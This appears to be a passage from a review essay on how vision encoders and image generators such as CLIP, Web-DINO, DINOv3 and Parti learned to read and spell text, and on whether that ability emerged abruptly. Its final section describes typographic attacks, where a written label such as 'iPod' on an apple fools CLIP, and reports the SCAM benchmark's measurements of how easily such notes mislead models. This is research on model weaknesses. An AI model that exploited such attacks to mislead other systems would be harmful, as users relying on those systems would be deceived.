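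But those two groups had also been trained on different pictures. Caption-trained encoders had usually learned from web images, which often contain writing, while self-supervised ones had learned mainly from natural photographs, which contain it much less often. *Cambrian-1* suggested that this explained the difference in reading.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, separated the two explanations by training both kinds of encoder on the same images. They couldn't use CLIP's own training set, so they took 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, a data set other researchers had used to reproduce CLIP. They trained one family of models on the images with their captions, in the same way as CLIP, and another family, Web-DINO, on the images alone.

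Web-DINO is trained with DINOv2, which uses no captions or labels. The method makes several altered versions of an image, for example by cropping it in different places, and trains the encoder to produce similar embeddings for all of them. Lettering could help the encoder recognise that two crops come from the same shopfront, although it isn't obvious that this training should teach it anything about writing.

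To test the encoders, Fan and colleagues connected each one to a language model and asked it questions from 16 standard tests, four of which concern text and charts. With 1 billion parameters, Web-DINO, which was trained on images alone, averaged 23.3 on those four tests, and the CLIP model averaged 36.5. As the models grew to 7 billion parameters, Web-DINO's average rose steadily to 31.4, while CLIP's stayed between about 35 and 37.

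Longer training also helped. The largest Web-DINO scored 26.7 after seeing 1 billion images, 31.4 after 2 billion, 35.6 after 4 billion and 39.4 after 8 billion, counting repeated views of the same images. A large MetaCLIP model that had seen 12.8 billion image and caption pairs scored slightly lower than that last result, at 37.3. After some further training at a higher image resolution, the same Web-DINO model scored 55.1. Web-DINO kept improving throughout only on the text and chart tests.

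Fan and colleagues found the same result with a second training method. They trained encoders as masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. These scored higher than Web-DINO on text and charts at every size they compared, with 32.7 against 30.2 at 5 billion parameters. This is perhaps because knowing which letter belongs in the middle of BAKERY helps a model restore a hidden patch there.

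Fan and colleagues then used SmolVLM2, a small model that takes in images and text, to filter the 2 billion training images. Selecting images with any readable text kept 50.3% of them, while selecting charts, tables or documents with readable text kept 1.3%. They trained encoders with 2 billion parameters on each selection. They showed every encoder 2 billion images, counting repeats, so the encoder with the smallest selection saw each image nearly 80 times.

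| Training of the 2-billion-parameter encoder | Average | ChartQA (charts) | OCRBench (text recognition) | TextVQA (text in photographs) | DocVQA (documents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images, with captions (CLIP) | 36.1 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 52.6 | 26.0 |
| All images, no captions | 26.8 | 23.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 19.0 |
| Only images with text, no captions | 33.2 | 31.4 | 27.3 | 51.3 | 23.0 |
| Only charts, tables and documents, no captions | 40.4 | 47.5 | 29.4 | 52.8 | 32.0 |
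| ImageNet photographs, no captions | 20.6 | 18.6 | 4.4 | 45.6 | 14.0 |

Choosing the right 1.3% of the images raised the average from 26.8 to 40.4, above CLIP's 36.1, without training the encoder on any captions. This is strong evidence that the writing in the pictures matters. The poor result from ImageNet suggests the same, though ImageNet is also far smaller and less varied than the web collection.

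It is less clear whether the filtered encoder reads better than CLIP. Most of its lead comes from charts, where it scored 47.5 against CLIP's 32.8, and it also did better on documents. But CLIP was 3.5 points ahead on OCRBench, the most direct test of text recognition. CLIP had also trained on the full mixture of images. A CLIP model trained on captioned charts and documents might have done better, so the comparison doesn't show that captions are useless.

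Other evidence suggests that captions still make reading easier to learn. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two encoders trained on the same 10 million images, one with captions and one without. Both classified ImageNet photographs about equally well, but on multiple-choice questions about text in images, the encoder trained with captions scored 47.5% and the other 40.0%. Both scored about 33% on documents and charts, which is low for a multiple-choice test and may only mean that neither could do the task.

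The gap remains in larger models. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a later image-only model that did far better than DINOv2 at classifying street signs, logos and products, which all require some recognition of characters, but was still far behind a strong model trained with captions. The paper explains that without pairs of images and text, a model has a much harder time learning what to associate with each written character.

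An encoder can therefore learn something about writing with or without captions, but without them it seems to need more images, a larger model or better-chosen pictures. Lin and colleagues were right that parrot captions, which repeat the text in an image, teach reading. If they meant that nothing else could, they went too far. BLIP did fail to learn from text that its captions didn't repeat, but it had trained on only 3 million pairs, with a task that rewarded matching captions.

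### How much language was left?

People have since repeated Fan and colleagues' result in stronger terms. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, write that visual representations "trained with no language at all" now match those trained with language. This is accurate about the encoder's training task but easy to misunderstand, because language was present in the pictures, in the choice of pictures and in the test.

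Web-DINO was trained without MetaCLIP's captions, but those captions had helped determine which images it was trained on. MetaCLIP's compilers selected image and caption pairs by matching the captions against a list of concepts, then balanced the result so that common concepts didn't dominate. The images for the filtered encoders went through a second selection. SmolVLM2, which could already read, had to recognise readable text to pick out the 1.3%. CLIP shaped LAION in a similar way. Fan and colleagues were open about this selection, since they wanted to find out how a different mixture of images would affect the results.

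The way Web-DINO was tested raises a harder problem. Web-DINO outputs only numbers and has no text encoder to compare them with. To get answers in words, Fan and colleagues used a small network, called an adapter, to feed its output into the language model Llama-3 8B. They first trained the adapter, then trained the adapter and Llama together on Cambrian-7M, the Cambrian-1 project's large collection of questions and answers about images.

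If that collection included reading exercises, some of the measured ability came from labelled examples of reading. The safest assumption is that it did, because such collections normally do. The tuning set in *MultiModal Code-Switching* (2026), for instance, contains questions about documents, charts and printed text, as well as artificial pages made to train models to read.

Reading exercises can't account for the whole result, however. Fan and colleagues kept the encoder frozen while they trained the other parts, so the exercises could not change what it had learned. They also used the same procedure for every encoder, which gave the language model the same reading practice each time. Yet the encoders trained on ImageNet scored only 20 to 21 on text and charts, whatever their size, and the original DINOv2 did no better. On OCRBench they scored about 5. The language model could not read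 letters that were missing from the encoder's output.

*Cambrian-1* reports that when training on the questions could also change the encoder, self-supervised encoders improved on several kinds of question but still struggled with text. That experiment used 737,000 examples, and using more narrowed the gap.

TextVQA scores are an imperfect measure of reading. An encoder trained on ImageNet scored 45.6%, only seven points below CLIP, even though its OCRBench score suggests it could hardly read. Much of the TextVQA score must come from something other than reading, such as guessing from the question and the scene. OCRBench separates the encoders much better.

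The tuning probably supplied the connection between shapes and letters. Web-DINO may produce different embeddings for BAKERY and PHARMACY, much as a person can tell apart two signs in an alphabet they have never learned, but its training included neither word as typed text. The question-and-answer training taught the adapter and Llama which pattern went with which word. The finished system's ability to read therefore came partly from unlabelled images and partly from labelled answers.

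Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* by leaving out the language model. They drew about 1,500 words and names on photographs and examined the encoders' embeddings. To isolate the effect of the lettering, they subtracted the embedding of the same photograph with the letters scrambled into a texture, and averaged the result over 96 backgrounds. Then they checked which words had similar embeddings.

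In the two largest DINOv3 models tested, 60% of country names had their capital among the ten most similar words. The figure for a CLIP model was 55%, and chance would give 0.6%. The words "Germany" and "Berlin" don't look alike, so the models must have learned some connection between them. The DINOv3 models did this without captions, labels or tuning on questions.

Gjølbye and colleagues don't know where the connection came from. A model might link two words because they appear in similar surroundings, or because they appear together in text inside the images. DINOv3's training images came mainly from public Instagram posts, which often have text laid over them. The researchers write that training without language supervision "does not mean training without exposure to language".

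The same test gave a much weaker result for Fan and colleagues' smallest model, the 1-billion-parameter Web-DINO. It was no better than an untrained network at grouping words by meaning, although it did better at matching singulars with plurals, which look similar. Its reading scores in Fan and colleagues' tests probably reflect some sensitivity to the form of words, with the language model supplying the meaning. The comparison did not include the larger Web-DINO models.

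### Reading from cropped objects

*MultiModal Code-Switching*, published in August 2026, also claims that models learned to read without anyone setting out to teach them. The experiments used systems that join a vision encoder to a language model. Developers normally begin by training the connection between the two on whole images and long captions. The researchers instead replaced the names of objects in each caption with the parts of the image showing them. In a sentence about a mug on a desk, the part of the picture showing the mug would replace the word "mug", and the system had to predict the missing word and the words that followed.

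This was meant to teach the system which words belong to which objects, but it also improved reading. Compared with ordinary training on the same images and captions, it raised OCRBench scores by an average of 2.8 points across four combinations of encoder and language model, and TextVQA scores by about 1.5. The paper calls this an emergent capability because the first stage of training had no data set dedicated to OCR.

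The researchers' main explanation is that objects often have writing on them. They used another model to check 500 cropped objects from each of their six image collections, and it found legible text in 10.0% to 30.8% of the crops, depending on the collection. A system can easily miss a small label in a whole scene, but a crop pairs the label with the words that describe the object.

Those words came from Qwen3-VL, a capable vision-language model that could already read and was used to write the captions. One of the example object descriptions is a white mug labelled "O.CO". A system that has to reproduce that phrase from a picture of the mug is doing a small transcription exercise. The system's vision encoder had also already learned from captions, and the later tuning included documents and other reading tasks.

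The comparison is still useful because both versions of the system had the same captions and later training. It shows that putting a crop next to its description makes better use of the text already there, but it provides little evidence about whether reading can appear without instruction. Removing the crops that contain writing and seeing whether the gain disappears would test the explanation more directly.

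### What "without reading supervision" can mean

CLIP learned to read "without being taught" only in the sense that nobody set out to teach it. Its training data included examples of how to read, in the form of parrot captions, which repeat text that appears in the image.

Web-DINO supports a stronger version of the claim, because its encoder learned to register writing without any typed text, and so without supervision in the usual sense. However, the language model that answered the questions did have labelled examples, and the pictures were chosen partly by their captions. The filtered encoders also depended on another reading model to select their images, but the largest encoder reached its 55.1 without that help. The DINOv3 results are the cleanest case, because the researchers found the connections between words without a tuned language model, although DINOv3 also learned from pictures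 that people had filled with writing.

None of these experiments produced a model that read well after training on pictures without text. The closest attempts were the encoders trained on ImageNet, which barely read, and Lin and colleagues' CLIP model trained on images without detected text, which responded only weakly to written words. On this evidence, the data view is right that the material for reading has to be in the training data, but it doesn't have to be in the captions. A developer who checked only the captions for signs of what a model might learn would have missed the evidence in the images.

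## Did the ability appear suddenly?

An ability can seem sudden in three ways. A model may begin to read partway through its training. A large model may read when a smaller one with the same training cannot. A company's new product may do something its last one couldn't, perhaps only because engineers swapped a component. Wei and colleagues define emergence by model size, but the most detailed evidence about reading comes from following models through training.

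### Reading during training

Park and colleagues trained new CLIP models on DataComp-1B, a collection of 1.4 billion image and caption pairs from the web. They did three training runs, of 256 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion samples. Each time the model is shown an image and its caption counts as one sample. They saved 32 copies of the model, called checkpoints, at even intervals during each run.

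To test the checkpoints, the researchers put together 3,000 triplets, each with a caption, the photograph it described and a picture of the caption's words. An image generator called FLUX.1 drew the words in varied fonts, colours and positions, and the researchers threw out pictures with wrong or illegible lettering. The model then compared each picture of words with all 3,000 typed captions and scored a point only if it ranked the right caption first. A model that couldn't read would get about one in 3,000 right.

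The three runs gave much the same result. The models got better at classifying ImageNet photographs from the start, but their reading score stayed close to chance until they had seen about 200 million samples. It then climbed sharply and eventually passed 70%. At the 200 million mark, the shortest run was more than three-quarters over, while the longest was less than a sixth of the way through. The onset therefore seems to depend on how much a model has seen rather than how far it is through its training schedule. A larger vision encoder followed the same pattern and ended up reading better.

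The checkpoints give a better idea of when the rise began than of how fast it was. They were 8 million samples apart in the shortest run but 40 million apart in the longest, where only four or five came before the rise. A climb that took 30 million samples could look like a single step in the longest run.

Park and colleagues also tested 114 publicly available CLIP models with various designs and training sets. Models that correctly classified less than about 40% of ImageNet photographs, without being trained specifically for that task, scored close to chance on reading. Above 40%, reading scores rose quickly. In their poster, the researchers call this threshold an "emerge point", where models begin to use symbols as well as the general content of a scene.

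However, a pattern across 114 finished models doesn't show that any one of them learned to read suddenly. Lin and colleagues' experiments also make it doubtful that a model needs 40% accuracy to read. Their large model trained on images without detected text was well above that threshold but responded only weakly to drawn words. Another model, trained only on images with text, was far below the threshold but responded to drawn words more strongly than a model that recognised objects three times as well. The comparison is rough because Lin and colleagues measured average similarity rather than ranking. Still, the threshold may just reflect how well a model recognises objects by the time ordinary web data has taught it to read.

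Park and colleagues suggest that contrastive training favours learning the general meaning of a scene first and symbols later. This is plausible, because recognising objects can remove a lot of a model's error before lettering becomes the main thing left to learn. It would explain why reading starts late, but not why it would start abruptly.

CLIP's developers had the impression that reading improved steadily over the project, and their published results look smooth too. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* covers eight CLIP models spanning an almost hundredfold range of computing power, and describes performance on new tasks as "a smoothly predictable function of compute". Overall performance could hide a jump in one task, but the linear-probe scores on film-review sentences turned into images also rose gradually, from the low 70s for smaller models to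 about 80% for the largest.

These results don't contradict the late onset, because comparing models that can already read won't show how reading began. The results come from finished models of different sizes, and OpenAI had trained each one for much longer than Park and colleagues' models took to start reading. Even the smaller ones did far better on the sentences than any rival encoder. The same limitation applies to Web-DINO, the image-only encoder whose scores on text and charts rose by about four points with each doubling of the images seen. Fan and colleagues took the first measurement in that series after a billion images.

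### How a ranking score can create a jump

The sceptics would reply to Park and colleagues that the models were learning to read all along, but the score didn't show it. A score that counts only how often the right caption ranks first among 3,000 could miss gradual progress, as a simplified example shows.

Suppose a model's similarity scores for the wrong captions scatter around an average in a bell curve, and the right caption's score scatters just as widely around a higher average. The right caption's lead is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely numbers scatter. A model that can't read has a lead of zero. The figures below come from this calculation, not from a real model.

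| Lead of the right caption | Wrong captions ranked above it, on average | How often it ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 720 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 240 | 7% |
| 3 | 51 | 30% |
| 4 | 7 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 92% |

When the lead grows from zero to one, the number of wrong captions ahead of the right one falls by half, but the first-place score rises by less than one percentage point because the right caption has to beat all 2,999 others. Against only one wrong caption, the same model would already be right 76% of the time. On an ordinary chart, this model would seem unable to read until its lead reached about two, and then seem to learn very quickly.

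A lead that grew steadily from the first day of training could therefore have produced Park and colleagues' curve, though the calculation shows only that this is possible.

### Jumps that researchers made on purpose

CLIP doesn't write words out, but the same effect is easy to calculate for a model that does. Suppose a model has to produce an eight-letter word and gets each letter right independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole word right is its accuracy per letter raised to the eighth power. At 50% accuracy, it gets 0.4% of words right. At 80% it gets 17% right, at 95% it gets 66%, and at 99% it gets 92%. Between 80% and 95%, the average number of wrong letters in a word falls by just over one, from 1.6 to 0.4, while the share of correct words almost quadruples.

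Schaeffer and colleagues put this in terms of model size. They assume that a model's loss on each token (a word or part of a word, or here a digit) falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. The chance of getting one token right is then

p = exp[−(N/c)^α]

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. The chance of getting L tokens right in a row is about p^L, which for a long answer stays near zero and then shoots up. The average number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which falls gradually. The formula treats errors as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this isn't true, but say the results resemble published jumps anyway.

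"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring method could make an ability seem to appear suddenly, using GPT-3 models on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When only fully correct answers counted, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in large models. When the same answers were scored by how many digits had to be changed, added or removed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models got more answers fully right than would be expected by chance.

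The three researchers then looked for the effect in vision models. They trained families of small networks that improved smoothly with size, and chose scoring methods that would make the improvement look sudden.

One family was autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it. The images were small colour photographs from the CIFAR100 collection. The average error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. Schaeffer and colleagues then counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off. For some cut-offs, the larger networks seemed to suddenly acquire the ability to rebuild photographs.

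The other two experiments used handwriting. Transformers, the type of network used in most language models, learned to classify handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection. Their accuracy on single characters rose gradually with size, but it seemed to jump when they had to classify several characters correctly to get any credit. The researchers got a similar result with a convolutional network, an older type of image model, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The jump looked clearer when they required up to five correct digits in a row and tested fewer network sizes.

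These experiments show that the choice of score can create a jump in image models, including ones that recognise characters, but not that it created the jump that Park and colleagues reported in CLIP models two years later. Schaeffer and colleagues compared networks of different sizes, whereas Park and colleagues followed the same models through training.

### What would settle the matter

Finding out whether reading began abruptly would require a measure that gives credit for partial progress, such as the average rank of the right caption, the probability the model gives it, or the gap between its similarity to the image and that of the wrong captions. Park and colleagues report none of these. They plot reading against both the training loss and the number of samples, but they use the same first-place score in both charts.

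They also used a less strict measure of reading, counting how often a typed caption matched the picture of its words better than it matched the photograph it described. This measure compares two images instead of 3,000 captions, and it also began to rise near 200 million samples.

This is some evidence of a real change, because comparing two images should reveal progress that a test with a long list of captions would hide. But each comparison is still scored as a yes or no. Even if the match with written words strengthened gradually, it could overtake the match with the photograph at about the same time for many captions, and the count would rise sharply.

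The saved checkpoints would be enough to settle the question. If the models learned gradually, the right caption should have been moving up from around 1,500th place well before 200 million samples. If reading began at that point, the caption should have stayed near 1,500th place until then. The first-place score could also help if plotted on a finer scale. In the simplified example, a lead of one gives about 22 first places in 3,000 attempts, compared with the one expected by chance. That difference is easy to detect but almost invisible on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%.

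Lin and colleagues' results hint that some learning happened earlier. They measured average similarity, which can rise gradually without crossing a threshold. With only 3 million training pairs, it was already higher for models trained on images containing text than for models trained without them. But average similarity doesn't show whether a model scores the right word above a wrong one, and a small data set doesn't necessarily mean a short training run, because a model can be trained on each pair many times.

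Changing the scoring method doesn't always remove a jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the sceptics' argument on language models, using checkpoints saved during training and two large sets of exam-style multiple-choice questions, MMLU and C-Eval. The test measured accuracy, the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. All three improved only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. The last two give credit for partial progress, so the scoring can't be the whole explanation for the jumps on these tasks.

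Reading might have a similar tipping point. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss Eric Michaud and colleagues' hypothesis that training data contains many separate small skills and that larger networks can learn more of them. A task that needs several such skills would become possible only when the last one is in place. Reading could be such a task, since a model has to detect lettering, distinguish the letters and connect them with typed words. Nobody has shown that CLIP learns to read this way. There is good evidence that reading starts late in training, but much weaker evidence that it starts abruptly.

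### Image generators and model size

Park and colleagues were able to make their test pictures because FLUX.1, released in 2024, could draw a whole sentence legibly. Two years earlier, image generators were known for garbled lettering. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular generator, listed its inability to render legible text as a limitation.

Drawing a word is a different task from reading one, but the generators of 2022 learned it in much the same way, from captioned web images. They are also a better case for studying model size, because Google researchers trained one design, Parti, at four sizes, with 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*). Parti represents an image as 1,024 codes from a fixed vocabulary of 8,192. It predicts the codes one after another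 from the user's prompt, and a separate network turns them into pixels.

The usual measure of image quality at the time was the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower scores are better. The score fell from 14.10 in the smallest Parti model to 10.71, 8.10 and 7.23 in successively larger ones. Yu and colleagues saw a large gain in quality between 750 million and 3 billion parameters, and a smaller one after that. But the 20-billion-parameter model precisely drew the text in two prompts where the 3-billion-parameter model did not. One prompt asked for a kangaroo holding a sign that reads "Welcome Friends!", and the other for a green sign reading "Very Deep Learning".

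The ability seems to have appeared as the models grew, while the general measure of quality barely changed. People who compared the two largest models also said the larger one matched the prompt better 62.7% of the time, and its advantage was among the greatest on prompts involving writing and symbols. But sample pictures and preferences don't measure how many letters a model gets right. Most viewers see a sign with one wrong letter in sixteen as a failure, even though the model has learned nearly all of the spelling. The last step in the series was also large, from 3 to 20 billion parameters, with no model in between.

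Yu and colleagues' method of choosing pictures could have sharpened the contrast further. Parti made 16 images for each prompt, and another model, trained to match images with captions, picked the best. A generator that spells a sign correctly in 1% of its images has a 15% chance of producing at least one correct sign in 16 attempts. If it improves to 10%, the chance rises to 81%. A selecting model that can read would make this modest improvement look striking. All four sizes of Parti used the same selecting model, so it favored none of them, but the selected pictures are a poor guide to how gradually spelling improved.

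### Why the generators couldn't spell

Google researchers soon found that size was only part of the problem. In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the leading generators never received the letters in a prompt. Their text encoders replaced each common word with a single number from a fixed list and broke only rarer words into pieces. If BAKERY were number 8,214 on the list, that number would not show that the word begins with B.

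Liu and colleagues tested whether such encoders had learned spelling anyway. They gave language models a word and asked for its letters separated by spaces, and counted an answer as correct only if every letter was right. The T5 family of models and PaLM, a much larger language model, don't receive a word's individual letters as input. ByT5, a family related to T5, does because it takes in text as individual bytes.

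| Model | Size | Very common English words spelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| T5 Base | 250 million | 14% |
| T5 Large | – | 12% |
| T5 XL | – | 50% |
| T5 XXL | 11 billion | 66% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 84% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 99% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 100% |
| ByT5 Base | 300 million | 97% |

(The T5 and ByT5 figures are for encoders that the researchers kept frozen while training the rest of the model to spell. PaLM had only 20 examples in its prompt, so the families aren't strictly comparable.)

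T5's rise from 12% to 50% is on another all-or-nothing score, which can make gradual improvement look abrupt. If every word had eight letters and errors were independent, accuracy per letter would only have to improve from 77% to 92% to produce that rise. Liu and colleagues call the largest model's near-perfect spelling a "spelling miracle" and say it appears only above 100 billion parameters. That finding depends on their cutoff for near-perfect, which was above 99%. With 62 billion parameters, PaLM already spelled between 97% and 99% of English words correctly at every level of rarity they tested. Even the largest PaLM spelled only 63% of Thai words correctly.

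Nobody had set out to teach PaLM to spell. Liu and colleagues did not trace how it learned, but they suggest it may have drawn on pronunciation guides, alphabetical lists, typing errors and words written with dashes between the letters. CLIP's ability to read was also unplanned, and came from traces in material that people had put online for other reasons.

The researchers trained several image generators with different text encoders to see how much the missing letters mattered. All were trained on the public LAION-400M dataset for the same number of steps. The researchers then asked for signs with particular words on them and checked the results with OCR, giving no credit for partly correct words. On common words, accuracy rose from 75% for the best generator without access to letters to 94% with access. On rare words, it rose from 47% to 83%. The gain appeared even with a ByT5 encoder 43%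 smaller than the largest T5 encoder.

The mistakes are a useful check on the eight-letter arithmetic, which treats errors as independent. Generators with T5 misspelled at least 10% of the most common words in all four attempts, and sometimes wrote "fighted" for "fought". They seemed to lack the spelling of particular words altogether, which independent errors wouldn't explain. Generators with access to letters made more scattered errors, such as dropping or repeating a letter. Partial credit would probably smooth the learning curve more reliably for scattered errors than for missing spellings.

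### Spelling from one product to the next

By late 2026, image generators spelled short English texts well. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), a paper on an Nvidia image system, includes scores for many generators on two tests. LongText-Bench measures how much of a requested passage appears in the image. CVTG-2K is harder because each picture must contain two to five separate pieces of text.

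| Generator | LongText-Bench, English | CVTG-2K, English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 96.0 | 90.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 97.6 | 77.9 |
| Seedream 4.5 (ByteDance) | 98.9 | 89.9 |
| SenseNova-U1.5 (open weights) | 98.8 | 94.8 |
| Nvidia's generator alone | 94.3 | 84.1 |
| The same generator with GPT-6 agents | 98.0 | 92.5 |

These scores are more lenient than the one Liu and colleagues used. According to the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), LongText-Bench counts how many of the requested words or characters an OCR system finds, and strong models now score close to the maximum. Its passages average only 120 characters. If a generator drew 99% of characters correctly, with independent errors, it would produce a flawless 120-character passage 30% of the time. It would produce a flawless 444-character passage, the shortest length in the MOSS team's own harder test, about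 1% of the time. A user who needs perfect text could therefore see the ability appear suddenly several times, first for signs, then for paragraphs and later for whole pages.

Counting only the requested characters also misses extra ones. *WeGenBench* (2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 drew 82% of the requested characters, but that only 43% of the characters it drew belonged there. The same generator scores 98.0 on LongText-Bench. The software that scores the images makes mistakes too. *UltraText Bench* (2026) warns that OCR can misread correct text, while AI models can read a misspelled word as if it were spelled correctly.

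Comparing products is the weakest way to find out whether an ability appeared suddenly, because so much can change between two releases. Nvidia's generator scored more than eight points higher on CVTG-2K when agents planned, checked and selected images, although the generator itself had not changed. Its developers had also rewarded it during training for images that another model rated as matching the prompt. Correct lettering counted towards that rating, so spelling in such a system is at least partly designed.

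How suddenly OpenAI's generators seemed to gain the ability could depend on the user's language. On LongText-Bench, *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) gives GPT-Image-1 a score of 0.956 in English and 0.619 in Chinese, and GPT-Image-2 about 0.96 in both. Users would have seen a large improvement in Chinese between the two releases but hardly any in English. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-Image-2, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from a larger model, more Chinese training data or a different design.

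## Is it reading, or recognising the look of words?

A model that matches a picture of the word BAKERY to the typed word may have identified the letters, or it may have learned what that whole word looks like, as a small child recognises a supermarket's logo before learning the alphabet. In either case, it may or may not connect the word with bread. All of these models could score well on a test of common English words.

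A model that works out letters should cope with a surname or part number it has never seen, while a model that knows words only by their look should fail on both and might confuse two words of similar shape. If a model connects written words with their meanings, it could sort shop signs by trade, but it might also mistake a label for the thing it names. Someone who knows only that a model "can read" can't tell which of these behaviours to expect.

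OpenAI's tests of 2021 leave the matter open, because CLIP could have got its results on words and sentences by either route.

### Words that nobody has seen

Nonsense words help distinguish reading from recognising the look of words, because a model can't have memorised the look of a word that doesn't exist. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) generated 20,000 strings of three to eight random letters and made a picture of each one. They then had CLIP match each picture to one of the 20,000 typed strings. It chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with once in 20,000 attempts for random guessing. With 20,000 real English words, it was correct 76% of the time.

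CLIP had almost certainly never seen a photograph of strings like "vfnpcd", so it must have registered something smaller than whole words. But it didn't need to register every letter to pick the right string. Three letters can be combined in 17,576 ways, so the first three alone would leave about one wrong candidate on average, and the first four would hardly ever leave any. The result is strong evidence that CLIP picks up several letters and something about their order, but weaker evidence that it registers every letter of a long string.

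The 14-point advantage for real words suggests that familiarity helps, although the entries in one list may also have been more alike than those in the other.

Materzyńska and colleagues next looked for where CLIP's embeddings hold this information. In the model they used, each embedding is a list of 512 numbers. They trained a projection, a simple operation that combines those numbers into a shorter list, to keep whatever helps match pictures of words with typed words. The projection worked best with 64 numbers. On words and strings not seen in training, the final version matched 92% of the real words and 88% of the nonsense, much better than the full embedding did. Most of the embedding evidently describes other things, which interfere with matching words by their spelling. The same 64 numbers were useless for recognising objects, with an ImageNet accuracy of 0.2%.

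They also trained a projection to do the opposite, keeping objects and discarding spelling. It matched only 1.4% of real words and almost no nonsense words. Its ImageNet accuracy was 50.4%, compared with 56.7% for the full embedding. The researchers call the separation clean, which is fair for spelling, but the six-point loss on ordinary photographs suggests that the two kinds of information overlap a little.

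### From words to meanings

Matching letters to letters doesn't require knowing what a word means. The best-known evidence that CLIP also connects written words with things comes from individual units inside the model, each a single number that rises when the model is given certain kinds of image. In March 2021 OpenAI described a unit that responds to a picture of a spider, to an image of the word "spider", and to the comic-book character Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. The company called such units multimodal neurons, after cells neuroscientists had found in the human brain. The most famous of those cells responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

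The Spider-Man unit links a word to a meaning, but it could do so without using the letters, by treating the look of "spider" as one more way for a spider to appear. The nonsense strings complement this evidence by showing sensitivity to letters where there is no meaning.

Studying single units doesn't reveal everything CLIP represents. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often identify photographs from San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco unit and suspected that the information was spread over many units. Embeddings of whole words reveal more than single units do. Goh and colleagues found that pictures of words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so the embeddings are roughly arranged by meaning. Gjølbye and colleagues' later result for countries and their capitals fits this well.

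A model can evidently learn what a script looks like without learning to read it. CLIP could recognise non-Latin scripts, but Goh and colleagues found that it could not connect words written in them to their meanings. OpenAI had built CLIP's training set from English search terms, so the model probably saw plenty of foreign signs but few captions that would have explained them.

Matching a picture of words directly with a photograph of what they describe is harder. Materzyńska and colleagues tried it with single names, comparing each photograph with pictures of the category names and leaving out CLIP's text encoder. CLIP chose correctly for 10.6% of ImageNet photographs and 15.6% of photographs of places, far above chance, which is below 0.3% in both cases. The same model did much better with typed names, scoring 56.7% and 37.3%.

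Park and colleagues gave their own CLIP models a similar test with whole captions. When shown a picture of a caption's words, the models could usually find the typed caption, but they found the photograph it described only about 10% of the time, and only after more than a billion training samples. A larger model reached about 20%. In every case, the models learned to match the picture with typed text before they learned to match it with the photograph.

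Park and colleagues suspect that their models often found the right typed caption by spotting a particular word, without processing the caption as a whole. If so, CLIP would handle a long phrase roughly word by word. This is plausible, since a phrase like "Person standing in the library by the books" contains several words that few other captions share. But they didn't test it, for example by shuffling the words or by offering wrong captions with the same words.

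The low scores may also understate how well CLIP represents meaning. Park and colleagues point out that contrastive training compares images with captions, never with other images. A white card with black lettering and a photograph of a library differ in nearly every visible respect, and all of those differences affect their similarity score. Gjølbye and colleagues' comparison with scrambled letters avoids this problem, and it found that CLIP captures a good deal of meaning. CLIP probably encodes more about single written words than the photograph test shows. There is little evidence either way for whole sentences.

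### When the label beats the object

A model that links the written word with the thing can also mistake one for the other. In OpenAI's best-known example, CLIP identified an apple as an iPod because a paper label on it read "iPod". OpenAI published these typographic attacks two months after announcing CLIP and noted that they require only pen and paper. Chelsea Voss, one of Goh's co-authors, confirmed the effect with linear probes as well as in zero-shot tests. The confusion therefore doesn't come only from the wording of the typed captions, although the available answers affect how often it appears.

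Nobody planned this weakness or the reading ability it depends on. A model that couldn't read would ignore the label. Materzyńska and colleagues suggest that CLIP confuses written words with the things they name because text on products and signs often appears next to those things. In most of CLIP's training images, it would have been right to treat the word "peas" on a tin as evidence of peas.

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured how common the problem is. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of everyday objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock next to a note reading "taxi". The photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words. The researchers also made a copy of each photograph with the writing covered in the colour of the note. They tested 99 models that, like CLIP, compare images with typed text, and asked each to choose between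 the object and the written word. On average, accuracy was 26 percentage points lower with the handwritten word visible than with it covered. When the researchers put the words back in a computer font, accuracy was 36 points lower than with the writing covered.

The results behind the average vary widely. Westerhoff and colleagues also tested some vision-language models, which join a vision encoder to a language model and answer in words.

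| Model | Correct with the note blank | Correct with a misleading word |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, largest version | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| A CLIP model trained on LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% |
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
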